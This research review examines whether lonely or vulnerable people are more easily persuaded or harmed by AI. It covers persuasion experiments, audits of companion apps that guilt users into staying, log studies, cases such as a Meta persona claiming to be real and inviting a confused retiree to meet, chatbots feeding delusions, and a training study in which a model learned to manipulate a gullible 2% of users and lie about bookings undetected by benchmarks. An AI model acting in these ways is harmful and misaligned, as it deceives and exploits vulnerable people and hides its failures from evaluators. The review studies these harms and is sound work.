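Other studies found larger effects from personalisation. In Salvi and colleagues' debate experiment with 820 participants, GPT-4 raised the odds of a change of opinion by 81.7% relative to a human opponent when it had the participant's personal details (cited in Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*). This figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human with the effect of the personal details, so it overstates the effect of the details alone. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages AI had tailored to a person's psychological profile worked better than untailored ones. Akbulut and colleagues note that the studies define personalisation differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

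The small effect in the largest study is good evidence against the idea that a model can find an irresistible political argument from a few demographic facts, but it is weaker evidence about exploitation. Scammers use personal information more to choose an offer, such as friendship for a widow or a loan for someone in arrears, than to improve an argument. The political experiments assigned the model a position to argue, so they could not measure the benefit of choosing the right offer.

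### Chatbots that reduce conspiracy belief

Persuasion can also help an isolated person. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people discuss conspiracy theories with GPT-4. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes how the chatbot helped people reject the theories by giving tailored counterarguments in long personal conversations. The researchers followed participants for two months and reported a lasting reduction in belief. A 2025 study by Esther Boissin and colleagues, cited in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), found that such conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human, so the effect does not seem to depend on a belief that machines are impartial.

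A chatbot could question a dubious investment for someone who has no friend to do so. If lonely people do respond more strongly to AI, they might be more easily harmed by a deceptive chatbot, but they might also gain more than others from one that argues for the truth.

One reason for caution is that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, as they did in a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. Another is that people have to choose to talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them. Participants in the experiments on flattery mostly preferred chatbots that agreed, so the people who most need their beliefs challenged may be the least likely to use such a chatbot.

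### Who is easier to persuade

A limited search found no experiment that measured loneliness or social isolation and tested whether it changed the effect of persuasion by AI. A few studies have tested other traits. Most give no confidence interval, but a rough one can be calculated from the p-values published in *Train Yourself as an LLM*.

| Trait | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim beforehand | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points when agreement was low and 3.7 when it was high (p < .001) |
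| Knowledge of the issue beforehand | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | AI's lead was 7.0 points when knowledge was low and 5.4 when it was high (p < .001) |
| Trust in language models | *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) | No moderation, in a sample of 1,523 |
| Trust in AI | *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) | β = .04, or roughly −.12 to .20 |
| AI literacy | *Train Yourself as an LLM* | β = −.04, or roughly −.26 to .18 |
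| Trust in language models | Carrillo and colleagues | Strongest predictor of self-reported change of opinion |

Of the 14 traits tested, only those in the first two rows made a significant difference to the AI's lead over human persuaders. A trait that made people easier for everyone to persuade would increase the AI's whole effect but leave that lead unchanged. People who already agreed also had less room to increase their agreement, which may explain some of the first result. The finding on knowledge is more relevant to isolated people, because someone who rarely discusses an issue with others may know less about it, but the difference is only 1.6 points.

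After loneliness, trust is the most obvious trait that might make people easier to persuade, but the results on it conflict. Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italians talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. People reported larger changes of opinion if they trusted language models more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or enjoyed hard thinking more. Extraverts presumably have more company than most people, so this profile doesn't fit an isolated person.

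The title's claim that AI can persuade "only psychologically susceptible humans" goes further than this evidence. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the study cannot show how much people would have changed without one, or separate b2 from b3 in the regression model. It also asked participants how much the conversation had changed their views, and people who like and trust chatbots may be more willing to say it had. The strength of participants' original opinions changed little over the four weeks.

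*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* is better evidence on this point, because it named trust as a possible moderator before data collection and found no moderation. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, trust did not predict how far people were persuaded, but the interval is wide enough to include a modest link. Trust could still matter in other ways. In an experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who were led to see a chatbot as politically biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive (0.21 to 0.42), and their general trust in chatbots fell by 0.10 (0.04 to 0.17). Suspicion of a particular chatbot's motives may protect people more than a low opinion of AI in general.

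There is even less evidence on age and money. In the Italian study, age helped predict how human the chatbot seemed and how firmly people held their views, but it was not a leading predictor of reported opinion change. Carrillo and colleagues also recorded household size and whether people had struggled to pay bills in the past year. The question about bills is a fair measure of economic distress, though household size is a poor measure of loneliness. With a comparison group that did not talk to an AI, the same design could test whether people in financial difficulty are easier to persuade.

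### What ordinary samples and short conversations can hide

An average can hide a large difference in a small group. If AI moves lonely people, who make up a tenth of the sample, by 16 points and everyone else by 10, the average is 10.6 points, and the difference can't be seen from that figure alone. Experiments the size of the largest political ones could find the difference if they included the three loneliness questions. With 77,000 participants, half of them in a control group and a tenth of them lonely, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations.

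The questions would not help if isolated people never take part. The political experiments recruited through Prolific, an online service that pays people to complete studies. Its members are comfortable online and used to dealing with strangers there. Some are surely lonely, but a housebound man of 85 who answers every phone call is unlikely to be among them. University samples are narrower. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 healthy young people, average age 23, through the University of Hong Kong. A chatbot made their moral judgements stricter or more lenient, and the change lasted at least two weeks. The study cannot show whether older or lonelier people would have changed more.

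The subject matter of the persuasion experiments may also hide a difference between lonely people and others. The experiments on social exclusion suggest that rejected people comply with somebody who offers acceptance. An AI that supplies 37 factual claims about transport policy doesn't offer acceptance, so lonely people may respond to it much like everyone else. They could still respond differently from others when an AI companion they have talked to for months says that a refusal would hurt it.

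A short conversation also gives people no time to form an attachment or lose their initial wariness. The median conversation in the 2026 political experiments lasted 14 minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). They conclude that the practical consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI, and lonely people may talk to it more.

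For example, suppose that each conversation moves a person by 10 points and that 40% of any accumulated effect remains after a month. Someone who has one conversation is 4 points from their starting position a month later. Someone who has the same conversation every month eventually reaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 16.7 points, just after each one and 6.7 points just before the next. This assumes that the effects add up, which a 15-minute experiment cannot establish. The Italian study gives a reason to doubt it, because people's convictions stayed stable over four weekly conversations.

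Like the experiment in the waiting room, these experiments could not detect the risk of having nobody to consult. Akbulut and colleagues even prohibited participants from leaving the browser window until the study was over, to stop them looking up the invented charities.

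## Observed behaviour of deployed chatbots and case reports

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their operators have a reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how popular apps respond when a user tries to end a chat.

### Replies to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer ones. The share rose above half in very long conversations, so the people who talk most are the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay.

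The researchers tested how six of the apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app, making small talk for four exchanges before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers then judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by hints that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

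The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The abstract also describes the farewells as "real", although they came from simulated users. The audit tested commercial products with a standard script, so real users may see more or less manipulation. The tactics appeared after a few lines of small talk, so the apps do not seem to use them only on lonely people. Lonely people would still encounter them more often if they used the apps more heavily.

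The researchers then tested whether the tactics work in two experiments. In one, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot built on GPT-4, sent a farewell and randomly received one of six replies, including a neutral one. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In the other, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was worded slightly differently in this experiment.

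| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

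All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer. Hinting that there was more to say worked best, apparently because it made people curious, and it did not make them significantly more inclined to abandon the app. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would have little reason to remove these hints.

Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies, but not why they spent more time in the chat. Many seem to have written back briefly to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects. In a review of 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% of the people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot.

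The most effective reply kept people talking for only about 80 seconds longer, and none of the experiments measured loneliness. One further experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the length of the earlier conversation mattered. Hinting that the chatbot had something more to say worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. Curiosity evidently doesn't require a relationship, but ten extra minutes of conversation is a poor test of what a relationship adds. The reply that appealed most directly to attachment was among the least effective, at least after such short conversations.

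### Rates in conversation logs

Studies of conversation logs cover real users but lack random assignment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Most of the research team worked at Anthropic or with its data, and they used language models to read the private conversations so that the researchers did not have to.

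The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential to distort beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each appeared in more than 0.01% of conversations.

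The model also rated how vulnerable the user seemed. Sharma and colleagues define vulnerability as distressing circumstances, "such as mental health crises, significant life transitions, or social isolation". About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. The more vulnerable the user appeared, the more often the conversation carried a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment, and the more often a risky conversation showed signs that the harm had occurred.

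That seems to show that isolation affects susceptibility, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Isolation is only one part of the definition of vulnerability, so the result could come entirely from people in a mental health crisis. The subject of the conversation could also explain some of it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software, and people are less likely to mention personal troubles when discussing software. The same model also judged both vulnerability and risk from the same text, so a user who writes at length about personal troubles gives it more material for both ratings.

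The logs also contain some information about whether users had other people to turn to, though the model's ratings rely only on what users chose to mention. In conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability, most users seemed to have partial support from other people, and strong support was more common than none. Among users who depended heavily on Claude, about a quarter had no support or had rejected it.

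OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. This group covers people who seemed attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. An estimated 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups overlap.

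These small percentages represent large numbers of people because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time. Anthropic's rates are per conversation, so the table applies them to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues do.

| Finding | Rate | At scale |
|---|---|---|
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
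| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 560,000 people a week |
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 conversations | About 300,000 conversations a day |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 76,000 conversations a day |

The first two rows count people and the last two count conversations, so they cannot be compared. One person in a bad week might account for dozens of conversations. The last two rows also depend on the assumption that other chatbots and their users behave like Claude and its users, which Sharma and colleagues do not expect.

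At such low rates, even small classifier errors can distort estimates. Suppose that 1,000 in a million users are attached to a chatbot, and that a classifier detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 800 attached users and 999 others, or 0.18% of all users. That is nearly twice the true rate of 0.1%, and more than half of the flagged users are not attached. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

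Checks against human judgement are only partly reassuring. Claude's ratings were within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only when the human rating was "severe". The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

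Other errors make the rates too low. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They consider this a minimum, since people seldom return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated positively more often than average. A company that relied on ratings to find harmful conversations would overlook many of them.

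### A man who set out to meet a chatbot

A well-documented case can show what happened to a person after their conversations with a chatbot, which bulk analysis of logs rarely does. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the death of Thongbue Wongbandue from interviews with his family and the full transcript of his chats.

Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

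On Facebook Messenger he came across "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. His first message was the single letter T, probably a typing error, and the chatbot began to flirt. He told it he had had a stroke and was confused. When it proposed meeting in person, he repeatedly asked whether it was real. It said it was, invited him to its apartment and gave a New York address. On the evening of 25 March he hurried out to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

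Wongbandue lived with his wife, was close to his children and exchanged messages with friends in Thailand, so he was not socially isolated in the usual sense. But his life had become more limited since the stroke, and Facebook had become his main social outlet apart from his family. Horwitz does not report whether Wongbandue felt lonely. The chatbot had little opportunity to isolate him further, because their whole conversation was only about a thousand words long.

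He also had more potential guardians than most people. His wife argued with him and hid his phone, his daughter tried to dissuade him, and his son called the police. The officers said they could not stop him from leaving, but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. His wife suspected that someone was luring him into a robbery, but nobody in the family knew that the friend was a chatbot until they looked at his phone the next day. His cognitive impairment explains what happened better than isolation does.

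The evidence that the chatbot contributed to his death is unusually strong, because the transcript shows it inviting him, giving him an address and claiming to be real. His daughter believes he probably would not have gone if it had not claimed to be real. A notice at the top of the chat labelled the messages as AI-generated, but the chatbot's first few replies pushed it off the screen. Meta declined to comment on the death. Its internal standards did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found the same persona still suggesting dates.

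### Delusions in long conversations

The conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* often lasted months, unlike Wongbandue's short chat. In that study, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. Every log contained signs of delusional thinking.

One user came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that killing OpenAI's employees was the right response. The user also declared love for the chatbot and felt watched. The user died by suicide while exchanging messages with it. This shows how bad such a conversation can become, but the case is not evidence about isolation because the published summary does not mention the user's friends, family or living arrangements.

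Across the 19 logs, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, for example by attributing grand importance to the user's ideas. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21% of their messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases, as Replika did with Jaswant Singh Chail, and discouraged violence in only a sixth.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation lasted more than twice as long as it otherwise would. Romance may have prolonged these conversations, or it may be more common among users who were already absorbed in them. The heaviest ChatGPT users showed a similar pattern, according to a *New York Times* report on research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Their conversations were more emotional and sometimes included pet names and discussions of AI consciousness.

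The logs cannot show whether these people were isolated beforehand, and only four of the 19 gave their age or gender. Moore and colleagues note that social isolation can turn mild delusional experiences into clinically significant ones. They also note that some participants' delusions badly damaged their relationships, so isolation could be a result as well as a cause.

Several lawsuits describe similar events. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a complaint alleging that ChatGPT fed an Alabama woman's religious delusions before she took her own life. In another case, a California man says that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions and contributed to a suicide attempt. OpenAI says that its models encourage users to seek help in the real world (*California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness*, Dunya News, 2026). These allegations are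 weaker evidence than the logs, because a complaint presents only one side's case and a court may reject it. OpenAI does seem to recognise long conversations as a weak point, since it says it is working to strengthen its safeguards in them.

### AI in romance fraud

Nikki MacLeod, a 77-year-old retired lecturer from Edinburgh, lost about £17,000 to someone she knew as Alla Morgan. According to the BBC's *Romance scammer duped £17k from me with deepfakes*, they met in an online chat group, and Morgan claimed to work on an oil rig in the North Sea. Morgan first asked for gift cards to pay for an internet connection, and later for money to travel to Scotland.

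MacLeod was suspicious and kept asking for a live video call. The scammers instead sent recorded videos they had made with AI. In one, the woman addressed MacLeod by name and said she was not a scammer, and MacLeod was "totally convinced". The report doesn't establish whether AI also wrote the messages, and romance scams like this one existed long before deepfakes.

MacLeod is the only person in these cases known to have described herself as lonely beforehand. Her parents had died during the pandemic lockdown and a long relationship had ended before she began talking to people online. By her own account, loneliness increased her exposure. It is unknown whether it also made her more likely to believe the videos. The BBC does not report how many friends she had or whether she told any of them about the relationship. Her bank eventually told her that she was a victim of fraud, and she recovered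 about £7,000.

Abigail Ruvalcaba of Los Angeles had people around her. KABC's *Woman conned out of life savings by scammers using AI* describes how scammers used AI to pose as an actor from the soap opera *General Hospital*. After taking $81,000 from her, they pressed her to sell her home so that she and the supposed actor could buy a beach house. She sold it for $350,000, about $200,000 below the price of similar homes, while her husband was still living there, according to Fox News' *LA woman scammed out of $81K and condo by fake celebrity impersonator*.

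The family took no part in the sale, and Ruvalcaba's daughter, who holds her power of attorney, has joined her in suing to reverse it. Their lawyer argues that Ruvalcaba cannot tell fact from fiction and so lacked the capacity to sell. The buyers' lawyer disputes this. As in Wongbandue's case, impaired judgement may matter more than isolation.

### Which cases reach the public

These cases show that a chatbot or a deepfake can lead a person to serious harm. They cannot show how often that happens, or whether lonely people are at greater risk, because nobody has counted the lonely people who used the same products safely. In most cases it is also unclear what would have happened without AI, since a person developing psychosis, for example, might have built the same delusion around a television programme.

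Journalists may also prefer some victims to others. Loneliness makes a fraud understandable to readers, and coverage often supplies it as the explanation. In an article about romance scams, Fortune (2026) follows the loss figures with the statement that there are "more lonely people than ever". The figures came from the FTC, which does not record whether victims are lonely. The effect of such a preference on the published cases is easy to calculate:

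odds that a reported victim is lonely = odds that any victim is lonely × relative chance of being reported

Suppose that a fifth of the population is lonely and that loneliness has no effect on the risk of fraud. A fifth of victims will then be lonely, or one for every four who are not. If a lonely victim's story is four times as likely to appear in the news as any other victim's, half of the victims in the news will be lonely. Readers would reasonably but wrongly conclude that loneliness makes people much easier to deceive.

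Unusual stories are also more likely to be covered. TechRadar's *‘She lost a lot of money. She almost lost her house’* concerns a woman who believed for a year that she was dating Jon Bon Jovi. The typical romance-scam victim, who loses about $2,000, is unlikely to get a feature article. Retelling then makes a single case look like many. MacLeod contacted the BBC herself, and the AI Incident Database lists several other outlets that retold her story.

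The most isolated victims could be missing from the public record, even while lonely ones are over-represented in it. If a chatbot harms someone who has no family or friends, there may be nobody to open the phone, recognise what happened and tell anyone. The public knows about Wongbandue because his wife and children found the messages and gave them to a reporter. Moore and colleagues obtained their logs from users or their relatives, partly through a support group. Lawsuits over deaths also need someone to bring them. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, including one about a 15-year-old whose family was seeking justice.

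### Benefits to isolated users

Users report benefits as well as harms. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, about 3% of roughly 1,000 students who used Replika said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students were lonelier than students in general. Selection affects this evidence too, and the survey had no comparison group, so it shows only that benefit is possible, much as the Wongbandue case shows that harm is possible.

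Trials provide better evidence of benefit, but the benefits are more modest. De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness for a while. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder improved more with a purpose-built therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. A waiting list is a fair comparison mainly for people who have no other help, such as a therapist.

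Some users in the Claude logs were in that position, including people who were living with abuse, who wrote that they were completely alone, or who felt unable to tell their doctors how bad things were. If such a person would otherwise stay silent, even an imperfect conversation could help, provided the chatbot does not confirm a delusion or discourage them from seeking other support.

Operators can steer users in such conversations towards other people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses to emotionally reliant users by about 80% in live use. Its example answer to a user who prefers AI to people is friendly but points out that real people can surprise and challenge them. OpenAI measured whether responses met its own guidelines, but did not report whether users went on to contact anyone.

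## Tests of AI systems with vulnerable users

OpenAI's estimate of an 80% reduction is an average over users it classed as emotionally reliant. Most published safety figures cover all users or all test prompts. Such a broad average can stay low even when a model treats a small group badly.

### How an average hides a failure

Suppose that a chatbot gives harmful advice in 20% of its conversations with 2% of its users, and never to anyone else. If all users talk to it equally often, its overall failure rate is

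0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, or 0.4%

Testers who sample 100 conversations at random have a 67% chance of seeing no failures. If they sample 1,000, they can expect about 20 conversations with the vulnerable group and four failures. Four failures in 20 conversations is consistent with a true failure rate between about 8% and 42% for that group. The testers would also need to know which 20 conversations involved the vulnerable group.

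The average can even improve while the vulnerable group fares worse.

| Invented figures | Failure rate for 98% of users | Failure rate for the vulnerable 2% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an update | 1% | 20% | 1.38% |
| After the update | 0.5% | 40% | 1.29% |

A developer who watched only the last column would release this update.

Training can produce this pattern without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most of them rewarded sound advice. The other 2% had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement.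 After training, the model encouraged the 2% and still advised everyone else appropriately. It also learned to do this when the profiles did not describe the users who rewarded encouragement as gullible.

The trained model scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so the benchmarks did not detect the change. The usual remedies were also unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In another setting, the model had learned to lie about failed bookings. Filtering out bad conversations stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

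Williams and colleagues chose how the easily swayed users would rate the chatbot, so their study shows what training does when such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Their assumption about ratings has since become more plausible, because Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave risky conversations above-average ratings. Models still fail vulnerable users on newer benchmarks, but these benchmarks test finished models, so they cannot show whether training on user ratings caused the failures.

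### The same advice for different people

A model that responds to everyone in the same way can still harm some people more than others. For example, advice to put spare cash towards credit card debt is sensible for someone with savings, but it could leave someone without savings unable to pay next week's rent.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how safety ratings of the same AI answers differ when the rater knows the user's circumstances. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then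 for a user with one of these profiles.

The answers scored about 5 ("safe" on the scale) for a generic user, but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. They scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability, so the generic rating was, if anything, slightly too strict for that group.

Users could presumably get safer answers by describing their situation, so the researchers added up to five facts about the client to each question. The score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. The choice of facts made no significant difference. The five facts that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to disclose were nearly the same as the five that professionals considered most relevant, with an average overlap of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for money. But these users only reported what they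 would disclose, and someone typing a quick question about a loan may mention none of it.

No human expert checked o3's scores. A rater that reads about debt, illness and isolation might mark an answer down just because the profile is worrying. Researchers could test for this by including questions to which the client's circumstances are irrelevant, such as how to remove a stain, and checking whether the scores stay the same. The highly vulnerable profiles also combined several problems, so researchers cannot attribute the two-point drop to isolation or debt alone. The method is inexpensive and good at finding unsuitable advice, but it does not show whether anyone would follow that advice.

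### Simulated users and companion chatbots

Persuasion and attachment develop over a conversation, so rating a single answer cannot capture them. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,300 test situations in which one language model plays the user and the model under test plays a companion. The simulated users' profiles draw on 23 attributes, including social support, distress and finances. The user model pushes the companion towards one of 13 kinds of harm, such as manipulation, control or self-harm. The companion model gets no hint of what is being tested. A third model, Claude Sonnet 5, judges whether the companion did the harmful thing.

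| Model playing the companion | Unsafe after one turn | Unsafe after seven turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| Average of all ten models tested | 9.8% | 28.1% |

In 84% of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, the companion's first reply was safe, so a test of only that reply would have missed the failure. Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail, so the increase doesn't show that replies become less safe as the model learns more about a user. If every reply carried an independent 9.8% risk, 1 − 0.902⁷, or 51%, of seven-turn conversations would contain a failure, far more than the 28% observed. The observed rates come from conversations in which users were trying to provoke a failure,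 so they don't measure the risk in ordinary use.

The main results are averages over all the profiles, so they do not show whether models behaved worse towards simulated users with little social support or money. Sorting the existing conversations by profile would not reliably show this either, because GPT-4o selected the attributes for their relevance to each kind of harm, and users with little support may therefore be concentrated in the hardest tests. A cleaner comparison would run each situation twice and change only one line of the profile, such as whether a friend visits every week or nobody visits.

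*CompanionBench* (2026) tries to distinguish real support from a performance of warmth. Models designed for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom. A lonely user who chooses a chatbot by how talking to it feels might well prefer one of them.

### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can give a new model the beginning of a real conversation and examine its next reply, instead of inventing a user. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 excerpts from 18 of the 19 users whose delusional conversations Moore, Anthis and colleagues had studied. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 judged the new replies for 16 behaviours, in categories such as delusional (for example, endorsing a user's delusion) and relationship (for example, expressing romantic interest).

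| Model | Delusional behaviours | Relationship behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

GPT-4o did much better on its second attempt, largely because the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o's second result of 50.3%, and GPT-5.4 is still a large improvement. Newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviours in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

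Longer conversation histories made the replies worse. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. This matters for people who talk to the same chatbot for months. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) presents an older benchmark that simulates the growth of a delusion in conversations of only 12 turns.

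Replaying takes the user's next message from the original conversation, so it can't show how a better reply might have changed what followed. GPT-5.1 was also an imperfect judge, since the method agreed with human labels 78% of the time. Everyone in the sample had come to harm, so there are no comparable excerpts from people who were unharmed or who were known to have plenty of social contact. The benchmark measures how models treat people in serious trouble, and testing whether they treat lonely users differently would require a second set of conversations.

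### Whether simulated users behave like lonely people

The Google DeepMind study is one of the few to compare real and simulated users of the same model. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants and also had language models play people discussing public policy. These simulated people varied in how much they knew and how strongly they resisted advice.

| Replies containing a manipulative tactic | Real participants | Simulated participants |
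|---|---|---|
| Model told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Model given only a goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The model manipulated both simulated and real people more when told to, and its most frequent tactics with both were fear, guilt and blaming an out-group. But the rates were more than twice as high with simulated people, probably because they behaved differently in conversation. A developer could therefore use simulated users to compare two versions of a model, but the resulting rate would not be a reliable estimate of how often the model manipulates customers.

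Comparing groups of users is harder, because simulation might not exaggerate the rate of manipulation equally for each group. Suppose a model manipulates 10% of lonely people and 10% of everyone else. If simulation doubles the rate for ordinary profiles and triples it for lonely ones, the test will show rates of 20% and 30%, and the difference will be entirely an artefact of the simulation.

A language model told to play a lonely person may mention loneliness in its first message, whereas a real person may talk about football for a week before bringing it up. If Cacioppo and Hawkley are right, real lonely people may also be guarded in ways that the model does not imitate. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini 3.8 Flash to play their users after it provoked the most failures in a comparison. That is a good way to find faults, but it favours provocative users over typical ones.

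Seven turns is also short compared with the histories of the 130 Replika and Character.AI users who donated conversations for *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Those histories had a median of 47 turns and a mean of 439.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating simulated users in conversations of several turns. To check simulations of lonely users, researchers could collect conversations from people who have answered the three UCLA loneliness questions, then have a model play people with the same scores. They could compare how soon each group reveals something personal, how often it objects, and how it says goodbye. Even a simulated user that passed this check could not lose savings or neglect friends, so its agreement to a bad investment would be a prediction about a person that only trials with people can test.

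### What developers report

OpenAI has tested for emotional reliance since at least October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of whether the model produces content that breaks the company's policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, the updated model behaved as desired in 97% of automated tests of emotional reliance, compared with 50% for its predecessor. Failures therefore fell by 94% in the tests, while OpenAI estimated an 80% fall in live use. Some gap is unsurprising, since the tests use deliberately difficult cases.

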